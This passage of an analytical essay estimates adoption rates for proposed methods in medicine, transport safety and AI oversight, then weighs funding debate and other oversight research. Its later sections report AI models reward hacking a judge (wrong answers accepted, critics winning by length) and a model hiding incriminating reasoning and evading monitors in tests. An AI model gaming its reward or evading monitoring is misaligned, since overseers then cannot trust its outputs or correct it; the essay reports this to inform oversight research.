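| Persistent objects (data structures that outlast the program) | Little used | No | No |
| Software engineering | Too broad for a clear verdict | No | No |
| Security | Too broad for a clear verdict | No | No |

The rate of late adoption is therefore zero of nine after seven years, and two or five of nine today, depending on the standard. Without the two broad categories, today's rate is between two and five of seven. With so few ideas, reclassifying one changes the rate by more than ten percentage points.

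Four of the nine ideas (type systems, formal methods, capabilities and security) aim largely at preventing errors or attacks, and none of them meets the strict standard. In the 2006 talk, Lampson also said that the "trusted computing base", the small protected core that projects such as KSOS had relied on, had not worked as a way to prevent catastrophes. He thought computer scientists had the theory to prove that a system meets its specification, but that doing so "doesn't scale" and that they could not get the full specification right. The two ideas that meet the strict standard, distributed computing and remote procedure calls, became routine once internet companies had more data and users than one machine could handle.

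## How often are medical discoveries and official safety recommendations adopted?

Records of proposals that nobody took up also exist in medicine and accident investigation. Old medical journals contain many early findings that their discoverers expected to lead to a treatment. In the best-known cohort of medical discoveries, 1% came into wide use within about two decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, publishes every safety recommendation it has made since 1967. It puts the acceptance rate of its recommendations at 82%.

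### From a promising finding to a common treatment

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading basic science journals and found 101 articles that clearly promised a major new treatment or means of prevention. They then checked what had happened to each technology, looking first for randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment or comparison group by chance. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* gives the results.

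| Stage reached | Technologies | Share of all 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear promise in the original article | 101 | 100% | |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a positive result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Wide clinical use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

The researchers chose the articles based on what their authors promised, regardless of what happened later, so this is a proper cohort. The sample is also favourable, because most findings never appear in a leading journal with a claim of this kind. With only 101 cases, the result is consistent with a true rate of wide use as high as about 5%.

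Few of the technologies failed in a trial. Researchers never published a randomised trial of 74 of them, and only 8 of the 27 they did test had no positive result. Technologies were about ten times as likely to reach human experiments if the original article had an author from industry, and about three times as likely if industry had supported the work. Companies may have pushed these technologies forward, or they may have been good at choosing ones that would have succeeded anyway.

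The best candidates did not necessarily advance to human trials either. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a review of 1,026 drugs tested in animals with strokes. The drugs that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. The others may have been no worse, although a good result in animals is weak evidence that a stroke drug will help people.

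Twenty years may also be too short. According to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, successful discoveries take a median of 24 years to get from the laboratory to the first highly cited study in humans. If so, about half of the cohort's eventual successes could have come after the researchers checked. But the median comes from a second study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, which started from highly cited clinical research and worked backwards, so it can't show how many discoveries will succeed. Even if the number in wide use eventually tripled, it would be only 3% of the cohort.

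*Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) covered a much larger sample, starting later in the process with articles in clinical journals. It checked which of about 2.4 million articles published between 2011 and 2020 were cited in UpToDate, an online guide that more than a million clinicians consult. UpToDate cited between 0.4% and 2.4% of the articles, depending on the specialty. It cited 36% of the phase III trials (large late-stage tests of a treatment) in internal medicine journals, but fewer than 10% of those in half of the 18 specialties.

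Citation is an imprecise measure of use. The guide may cite a trial to warn doctors against a treatment, or cite a review that includes the trial instead of the trial itself. Articles from 2020 also had almost no time to be cited, but this matters less because three quarters of the phase III trials that the guide cited were cited within a year of publication.

### How 17 years and 14% were calculated

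People who write about medical research often quote a different rate, saying that it takes 17 years for 14% of original research to benefit patients. Both numbers come from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000).

Green (2014), in *Closing the chasm between research and practice*, sets out the losses behind the 14%. Researchers never submit 18% of their studies to a journal, usually because the results were negative. Journals turn down 46% of the studies they receive. Poor indexing hides 35% of the published ones from anyone searching a database. Half of the rest do not make it into the systematic reviews that guidelines and textbooks rely on. The share left is

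0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.144

The calculation stops at reviews and assumes that doctors will eventually apply everything the guidelines recommend. So 14% is the estimated share of studies that reach a review, not the share of treatments that reach patients. A treatment can spread to every hospital even if journals rejected half of the trials that supported it. An unpublished negative trial is a loss to science, but it never gave anyone a reason to adopt the treatment. The four percentages in the calculation also come from separate studies of different material. In *Making research relevant*, Green (2008) described the result as a "summing of discursive measures" and expected it to change as publishing and indexing changed.

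Writers who repeat Balas and Boren's number have changed its meaning. *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies* describes it as the share of "evidence-based research outcomes" that people implement in real-world settings. That would be the adoption rate for findings already shown to work, and Balas and Boren's chain of losses does not measure that rate.

Balas and Boren based the 17-year figure on nine medical procedures. They divided the share of eligible patients receiving each procedure by the number of years since its landmark trial, and got an average increase of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure takes 15.6 years to go from no use to 50%. They attributed 6.3 of those years, their minimum estimate, to getting evidence into databases, reviews and textbooks, and the other 9.3 to doctors acting on it. Adding about a year for a journal to accept and publish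 the study gives roughly 17.

The last column of the next table shows the results of applying the same method to each procedure separately. The year of each usage figure comes from the source that Balas and Boren cite.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Reported use | Years to reach 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% | 45 |
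| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 36% | 28 |
| Eye examinations for diabetics | 1981 | 38% | 21 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 62% | 12 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70% | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% | 8 |
| Stool tests for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% | 18 |
| Foot care for diabetics | 1993 | 20% | 13 |

The waits range from 8 to 45 years and average about 20. Balas and Boren got 15.6 because they averaged the speeds instead of the waits, which gives the fast procedures more influence. They also assumed that use grows in a straight line, whereas new practices usually spread slowly at first and then faster. Only four of the nine procedures had passed 50%. Experts had come to recommend all nine, so the sample could not include a treatment that looked good in a trial and then disappeared. The 17-year figure therefore estimates how long successful procedures take to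 be adopted, and it has the same survivorship bias as a list of precedents.

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found few that were comparable. Only Balas and Boren's followed research as far as actual use. Two other publications arrived at 17 years, but for different parts of the process, so the agreement is a coincidence. Morris and colleagues also objected that Balas and Boren had added up averages from unrelated studies. For one stage, which took between 6 and 13 years, Balas and Boren had used the lower figure, and using the higher one would extend the total to 23 years.

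Despite this, people still often quote the 17-year figure. Within a year of Balas and Boren's article, the influential report *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) cited it for a delay of 15 to 20 years. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, checked 135 recent articles that cite Balas and Boren and found that 77 repeated the 17-year figure.

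In April 2026, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues published a plan, in *Does It Really Take 17 Years*, to measure the delay in adoption again, using 159 articles on trials of anaemia drugs for kidney patients. They chose articles already used in a guideline, so the study will again measure the delay only for research that was adopted. They acknowledge this and say that later studies should include trials that may never reach a guideline.

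### What the Board counts as accepted

The Board's acceptance rate has hardly changed in decades. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with very little variation in between. This suggests each figure covers all recommendations up to that year. A trade report, AINonline's *NTSB* (2007), said that 82% of more than 12,100 recommendations "have been implemented" and that 989 were still open. If the Board calculated its rate from closed recommendations only, the accepted share of all recommendations at that time was about 75%.

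"Implemented" is a stronger word than the Board's definition justifies. Under NTSB's *Status Explanation*, a recommendation is "Closed--Acceptable Action" when the recipient's response indicates that it has completed an action that complies. The Board may also accept an alternative to what it asked for. It has separate categories for recommendations that events have overtaken, that a newer recommendation replaces, or that it should not have sent because the recipient was already complying. The rate depends on whether the denominator includes these cases, and the published list does not explain how the Board treats them.

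An accepted action can be small, as a recent case shows. In September 2022, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. The mechanism that adjusts the angle of the tail had come unscrewed in flight because its lock ring was missing. Investigators also found that some owners had fitted unapproved moisture seals, which could make the mechanism harder to assemble correctly.

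According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they take the mechanism apart. It also gave clearer assembly instructions and sent every operator a message about the seals. The three recommendations were sensible and cheap, and the manufacturer did what the Board had asked. The Board closed them in April 2026, but it closed the one about the seals because the manufacturer had sent the message, which does not show how many operators removed the seals.

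The Board says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years, but the time can vary widely. NTSB (2019) lists eight recommendations closed that year, whose numbers show that one was issued in 2018, two in 2009 and one in 2004. All eight were on or linked to the Board's list of most wanted improvements, so they were probably harder than average. In 2025 the Board issued 131 recommendations and closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so 88% of the closures in those two categories were acceptable. Dividing 67 by 131 would not give an acceptance rate, because most of the recommendations closed that year were issued earlier, and the Board counts closures once for each recipient.

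Other sources describe the same rate in different terms. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) cites Barry Sweedler, a former Board official, who reported that recipients had "accepted and implemented" over 80% of nearly 9,000 recommendations made up to 1995. In a fact sheet that the journalist Dan Pimentel quotes, the Federal Aviation Administration says only that it and the Board "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time", and such agreement can come years before an airline changes anything.

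### Fifty years to positive train control

Positive train control was one of the recommendations the Board waited longest to see adopted. A computer on the train tracks its position, its speed, the limits ahead and the distance it needs to stop. If the driver does not brake in time for a red signal, a speed limit or a stretch of track where people are working, the computer stops the train. The system does much the same job as the automatic train protection that Britain decided against fitting to its whole network.

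In August 1969, two passenger trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration study whether it could require some form of automatic train control. This wording affects a count of adopted recommendations, because the agency could have complied by doing a study without changing any trains. The Board put positive train control on its first list of most wanted improvements in 1990 and kept recommending it.

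The law finally changed in 2008. That September, a commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress required positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain very dangerous chemicals. Railways were supposed to finish by the end of 2015, but Congress extended the deadline. In December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles the law covered.

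The wait was 50 years, counting from the 1970 recommendation. That figure overstates the resistance, because the radio and satellite equipment the modern system uses did not exist then. Burlington Northern, a freight railway, tested a satellite-based version in Minnesota in the late 1980s and decided not to install it across its network. The wait was about 30 years counting from that test.

Railways objected to the cost of positive train control, which the Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 at about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. The Board had pressed for the system for four decades without overcoming this objection, but Congress overrode it within weeks of the Chatsworth crash. The Board counts about 150 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented, with about 300 deaths, and only one of them led to a national requirement. Chatsworth on its own looks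 like strong support for Friedman's view that a crisis brings old ideas into use, but an advocate who expected the next crash to bring in positive train control would nearly always have been wrong.

### Nuclear safety issues that ended without a new rule

NUREG-0933, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's register of generic safety issues, lists suspected weaknesses that could affect many reactors. For each new issue, the Commission's staff estimated how much a remedy would cost and how much it would reduce the public's exposure to radiation. They used these estimates to rank the issue as high, medium or low priority, or to drop it. For each issue they later resolved, the register records whether a new requirement resulted.

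Two important issues from around 1980 ended differently. Issue A-44 concerned a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside power supply and its emergency generators. The Commission resolved it in 1988 with a rule requiring every plant to be able to cool its reactor through a blackout of a specified length. Issue A-45 asked whether plants needed better ways to remove the heat that a reactor still produces after it shuts down. That year, the Commission decided that no single change was worth imposing on all plants and left the matter to studies of individual plants.

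Both issues count as resolved, so the share of resolved issues in the register would be a misleading adoption rate. Counting only new requirements would be closer, but an issue is a suspected problem, not a proposed method, and the staff may have dropped some issues because they found the danger too small to need a remedy. The register can therefore be used to measure how often a safety concern led to a new rule, but not how often the industry adopted a remedy that somebody had worked out.

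### Adopted practices that did not work

All of these rates count adoption as success. Morris and colleagues mention two heart attack treatments that show why this can be wrong. Clot-dissolving drugs save lives, but according to Balas and Boren, experts did not recommend them until 13 years after trials had shown that they worked. Meanwhile, doctors widely used lidocaine to prevent abnormal heart rhythms for 25 years without any evidence that it worked.

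Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) found 363 studies of established medical practices in ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of these, 146 (40%) were medical reversals, meaning that the practice turned out to be no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

Two later searches found lower rates. After removing 19 candidates that systematic reviews contradicted, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, identified 396 reversals among 1,644 randomised trials of established practices, or 24%. Systematic reviews confirmed about half of the 396, and were inconclusive or did not exist for most of the others. In cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals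 among 495 such trials, or 13%.

There are enough reversals to show that expert committees can approve, and hospitals can adopt, practices that don't work. But it doesn't follow that between 13% and 40% of everything doctors do is useless, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, and editors of leading journals favor surprising results.

One of the reversals in the list by Herrera-Perez and colleagues concerns a safety method. National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs of stroke patients who can't move, so any count of adopted methods would have included the stockings as a success. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, published in 2009, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Side effects occurred in 5% of patients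 with the stockings and 1% of those without.

The NTSB's 82% acceptance rate has the same weakness. The agency said in 2008 that it did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. Many of them probably do help, since most respond to a fault that investigators found in a real accident, but the acceptance rate is not evidence that they help.

### Why one rate is 1% and the other 82%

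The medical cohort can be used to estimate how much of the gap depends on where the count starts and what counts as success. Of the 101 technologies, one came into wide use, a rate of 1%. Counting only the 19 that had a positive trial raises the rate to 1 in 19, or 5%. Also treating a licence as success, which is closer to the Board's idea of an acceptable action, raises it to 5 in 19, or 26%. All three rates come from the same cohort, so the whole rise from 1% to 26% is due to the maturity of the proposal and the definition of success.

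The rest of the gap is harder to divide among causes, because the Board's recommendations differ from medical discoveries in several ways. The Board sends a specific request to the organisation best placed to act, whereas a journal article is addressed to nobody in particular. The Board can't force anyone to comply, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer its recommendations to the department within 90 days and to give written reasons for any refusal. The correspondence is public.

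Most of what the Board asks for is probably also much cheaper than developing a drug. Rewriting a page of a maintenance manual takes an engineer a few days or weeks, whereas a new drug needs years of trials before anyone knows whether it works. But the same Board, with the same authority, asked for positive train control, which cost billions of dollars. It waited half a century, and then only an act of Congress brought the system into use. One case can't show how much cost matters on average, but in this one the Board's authority was not enough to get an expensive system adopted.

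### The closer match for an untried safety method

A safety method that researchers have published but nobody has tried outside the laboratory most resembles the 101 medical discoveries. Its inventors have some evidence and say it could prevent serious harm, but no organisation has agreed to use it and its development still needs funding. Nearly three quarters of those discoveries stopped at this point, before any published trial, as did PSOS, which never got beyond a specification.

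There is a reasonable case for comparing safety methods with the Board's recommendations instead. New drugs face unusual obstacles, since the human body is poorly understood and regulators demand long trials. Engineers can often test software or a working procedure in weeks and correct it if it fails. A safety method may also be meant for a few companies that its inventors could name, much as the Board names its recipients, and some inventors work for those companies. In the medical cohort, discoveries with industry links were much more likely to reach human trials. For a method with these advantages, a 1% chance of adoption is probably too pessimistic.

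Despite these advantages, 82% is not the right rate for published methods. The Board usually asks recipients to do something they already know how to do, and it counts a completed response as success. A published method would be comparable only once a trial had shown that it works and an official body had asked a particular organisation to use it. Official backing does not replace the trial. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration backed anti-misting fuel but abandoned it after a single full-scale crash test.

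## What does the record imply for AI oversight methods not yet in use?

Research on AI oversight is too young to have a cohort as large as the 101 medical discoveries, but it has a list of methods compiled before their outcomes were known. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed two methods for making AI systems do what their users intend and described six alternatives. Following all eight to the present gives a rough adoption rate for the field.

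### Eight methods from 2018

A method counts once if the agenda presents it as a way to make a system act as its user intends. Ways of collecting feedback or testing a finished system don't count, because they only support other methods.

- Reward modelling: people rate a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system trains on those predictions. This is the usual form of learning from human feedback.
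- Recursive reward modelling: systems that developers have trained with reward modelling help people rate the next, more capable system.
- Imitation learning: the system copies what people do.
- Inverse reinforcement learning: the system infers what a person wants from her behaviour.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a person and a system work towards a goal that only the person knows at first, so she has a reason to show the system what she wants.
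- Myopic reinforcement learning: the system maximises only its immediate reward. MONA is a recent relative.
- Imitating expert reasoning, a form of iterated amplification: the system learns to split a hard question into easier ones, as an expert would.
- Debate.

Leike and colleagues illustrate recursive reward modelling with an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so other AI systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and track the characters, and the user rates each draft from their reports. Developers would first train these assistants on the user's feedback too, which is easier to give because each assistant does a simpler job. The method works only if judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one system to the next.

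Iterated amplification starts with a person who answers questions with a model's help. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, for example, she might ask the model for the population, the number each Dane eats in a year and how long shops store them. Developers then train the model to imitate the answers that the person and model reach together (*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, 2020). The improved model helps her with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on algorithmic problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Debate was at a similar stage. *AI safety via debate* (2018) reported a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits and only proposed debate in ordinary language.

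### What developers say they use

Developers document reward modelling better than the other methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", the same wording Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", although some of those preferences may come from AI models rather than people. Other developers use similar methods, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that current training often relies on human or AI feedback.

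Imitation is also in use, if the term covers learning to predict human-written text, which is the first stage of training large language models. Leike and colleagues doubted that imitation would stay competitive in the longer term, because a perfect imitator can do only as well as the person it copies, but they expected it to be a useful stepping stone.

The status of recursive reward modelling is less clear. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model whose training other models played a significant role in supervising. That could be an altered form of the method. But in the 2018 proposal, AI assistants help a person who still gives the feedback, so a model that awards the rewards alone would be a different arrangement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions improvements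 to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but neither it nor the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains who or what does the grading.

There is no public evidence that the other methods have been used in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports "no documented case" of the leading AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production.

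| Method | Public evidence from 2025–26 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Anthropic trains on preference data | In production |
| Imitation learning | Developers train on human-written text | In production, broadly defined |
| Recursive reward modelling | Other models helped supervise GPT-6 Astra's training | Possibly in altered form |
| Debate | Training experiments | Research; production use not disclosed |
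| Myopic reinforcement learning | Experiments with MONA | Research; production use not disclosed |
| Expert reasoning and amplification | No documented use | Not disclosed |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | No documented use | Not disclosed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | No documented use | Not disclosed |

No method in the table is marked "not used", because laboratories publish little about how they train their models and do not have to list the methods they rejected. Two of the eight methods (25%) are documented as used in production, or three (38%) if we count the one that may be used in an altered form. The true figure could be higher if laboratories use some of the other five without disclosing it.

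### How little two in eight can show

The record covers only eight methods over eight years, which is too little to show whether laboratories will eventually adopt all of them or only some. Suppose the average wait for adoption is 20 years. We would then expect between two and three adoptions by now if laboratories eventually adopt all eight methods (8 × 0.33), and about one if they eventually adopt only 40% (8 × 0.13). The two adoptions so far are consistent with either case.

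The methods also had the same advantage as the medical discoveries with industry links. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wrote the papers on reward modelling, amplification and debate, so the methods' inventors worked for the kind of company that would have to adopt them.

Selection also affects the choice of agenda. Leike and colleagues built theirs around reward modelling, which later became standard, and people might remember the agenda less well if the method hadn't caught on. Leike and colleagues mention another agenda of the period, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents. A cohort drawn from that one would probably contain no adopted methods. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* offers a later list, but many of its proposals are variants of iterated amplification. Counting each variant separately would lower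 the adoption rate without adding much information.

Two well-known methods from 2022 and 2023 could be added to the list. In constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written set of principles, and its judgments help train the next model. Anthropic still trains toward the values in Claude's constitution, so the method, or a descendant of it, is in production. Weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI introduced, uses a weaker model's labels to train a stronger one, hoping that the stronger model will outperform the weaker one. Researchers have continued to develop it. *EnsemW2S* (2024), for example, combines several weak models to supply the labels. Developers have not disclosed whether they use weak-to-strong training in production.

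Adding constitutional AI alone would raise the rate from 25% to 33%, and adding both would raise it to 30%. But constitutional AI comes to mind largely because Anthropic adopted it, and leaving out the dozens of proposals from the same years that don't come to mind makes the updated list a precedent list again. A fair update would follow every method in a survey published in, say, 2022.

The 25% is also the wrong rate for a researcher whose method is still unused, because laboratories adopted both successful methods early. OpenAI made models trained with reward modelling the default for its customers in January 2022, little more than three years after the agenda appeared. Six of the eight methods had no documented use in production five years after the agenda. Laboratories may since have adopted one of those six in altered form, but there is no clear case of them adopting any of the others.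 This is weak evidence too, because even if each of the six had had an independent 39% chance of adoption since then, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none adopted.

### The chance of adoption before a deadline

An oversight method has to be in use before the systems it oversees can do serious harm. In the earlier illustrative model, organisations eventually adopt 40% of methods, after an average wait of 20 years, and a method unused after 10 years has a 29% chance of ever being adopted. Its chance of being adopted within the next five years is much lower.

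After 10 years, 843 of the model's 1,000 methods are still unused, and organisations will adopt 243 of them later. Each of those 243 has a 1 − e^(−5/20), or 22%, chance of being adopted in the next five years, which gives 54 expected adoptions. If nobody knows which unused methods are among the 243, the chance that any given one is adopted in those five years is 54/843, or about 6%.

AI laboratories might decide faster than railways or hospitals, so the table repeats the calculation with an average wait of five years. The calculation still assumes that organisations eventually adopt 40% of methods and that this one has gone unused for 10 years.

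| Time left | Chance of adoption if the average wait is 20 years | If the average wait is 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2% | 2% |
| 5 years | 6% | 5% |
| 10 years | 11% | 7% |
| 20 years | 18% | 8% |
| No deadline | 29% | 8% |

Faster decisions barely change the figures for the next few years. In a field that usually adopts methods quickly, any method that will eventually be adopted would be adopted sooner, but ten years of disuse is also stronger evidence that this method never will be.

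How much time is left depends on the forecast. Automated AI research is a natural deadline, because AI systems would then be building their successors with less human involvement. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 18 months from now, though company targets tend to be optimistic. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date moved to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation, so the forecast depends heavily on wording. The survey also predates three years of rapid progress. Between 18 months and 20 years, the chance in the table's slower field ranges from 2% to 18%.

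The need for oversight is already growing, so assigning it a single date is a simplification. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. A method adopted in 2030 might come too late for some of the danger but still help with the rest.

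The model also assumes that the yearly chance of adoption stays the same, but a crisis or a sudden need could raise it. If it tripled for the next five years, the chance of adoption in that time would rise from 6% to 15% in the slower field. No increase could raise that chance above 29%, because the model assumes that laboratories would never adopt the other 71% of methods.

### When a low chance is worth paying for

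Whether to fund the research depends on more than the chance of adoption. Let p be the increase in the chance of timely adoption that the work brings about, B the benefit if laboratories adopt the method in time, N the benefits that need no adoption, and C the cost. The expected net benefit is

p × B + N − C

The table compares four invented projects, each costing one unit. The last is a tool that laboratories have already asked for.

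| Project | p | B | N | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused method with a large benefit | 6% | 50 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, with 18 months left | 2% | 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unused method with a modest benefit | 6% | 10 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Tool that laboratories want now | 40% | 10 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

A 6% chance justifies the first project but not the third. A funder with only one unit to spend should still choose the wanted tool. The unused method would be a better choice only if its benefit were more than about 67 times its cost, because 6% of 67 and 40% of 10 are both about 4. People who expect advanced AI to threaten millions of lives will think that ratio easy to reach, though they may also expect a wanted tool's benefit to be more than 10 times its cost.

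The table's 6% is a generous estimate of the project's contribution because it includes the whole chance of adoption. If the method would have had a 4% chance anyway through other teams' work, the project adds only two percentage points, and its value falls to that of the method with 18 months left. B can also be smaller than it looks, or negative, if a method gives a laboratory false confidence in an unsafe system.

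N is real but easy to exaggerate. Research on an unused method can produce evidence that laboratories need for other purposes. Its ideas can also be reused. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, takes methods for making simple learning systems act cautiously and adapts them to AI agents built on large language models. The work also trains people, such as Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification and now runs Anthropic. But he might have had much the same career without that paper, and most alternative projects train people too, so N is the same in every row.

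### The case for continuing with debate

A base rate is the same for every unused method, but a researcher could point to progress on debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One copy of the model answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and another criticised the solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share.

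Without a critic, the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. It reached 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, because on tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

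Laboratories that already use one model to judge another could adopt debate by adding a critic, without redesigning everything else, so debate is a smaller change than PSOS or Ada was. The result without a critic matters to these laboratories even if they never adopt debate, because they may be using that method now.

Demand for new methods may also grow. OpenAI monitors its models for misbehaviour partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. It reports that GPT-6 Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor and reveals less incriminating information in it. The model sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. This supports the forecast behind MONA that methods with little use today will become necessary as systems improve.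 If the need is new, a method's long disuse is weaker evidence about its future.

### The case for other work

The methods that laboratories adopted from the 2018 list also improved their products. Reward modelling and imitation turned language models into assistants that people would pay for, while debate requires extra computing and has not yet shown a commercial advantage. Leike and colleagues expected this to matter, and asked that training aligned systems "should not face drawbacks in cost and performance". In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate was slower to reach its peak accuracy, partly because only half of each batch of training examples improved the solver's answers.

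The experiment also worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Many of the tasks for which laboratories need debate also lack the single correct answer that a mathematics problem has.

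It is also uncertain whether debate would keep working as systems improved. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate when the gap in ability between overseer and system was held equal, but the success rates of all four games fell as the system grew stronger. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that the theory leaves unclear how to train a model to compute something that its trainers cannot compute themselves.

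Laboratories may also have a more urgent problem than the one debate addresses. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-written code will overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody can, work on it stops until somebody can. These audits don't require any change to how a model learns, but no laboratory is known to require them, so the base rate for unused safety methods applies to them too, despite their simplicity. Funders have more reason to support monitoring because it is already in use. OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all use of Astra in which the model operates outside tools, "with significant compute cost".

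### Paying for one stage at a time

A funder doesn't have to decide the whole future of a method at once. Take the project with a modest benefit, which has a 6% chance of timely adoption, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1. Leaving aside any benefit that needs no adoption, it loses 0.4 on average (0.6 − 1). Suppose a first experiment costs 0.2 and has a 30% chance of a good result. After a good result, the chance of adoption is 20%, and after a bad one it is zero, so the overall chance is still 6%. The funder pays the remaining 0.8 only if the result is good. The expected net benefit is then

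0.3 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8) − 0.2 = 0.16

Funding a method in stages doesn't make it more likely to succeed, but it saves the funder most of the money if the method fails. For debate, a suitable first stage would be to train on long programming tasks whose answers are known but hard for the judge to check, and to let the critic write as much as it needs. If the critic still wins by fooling the judge, the funder can stop there.
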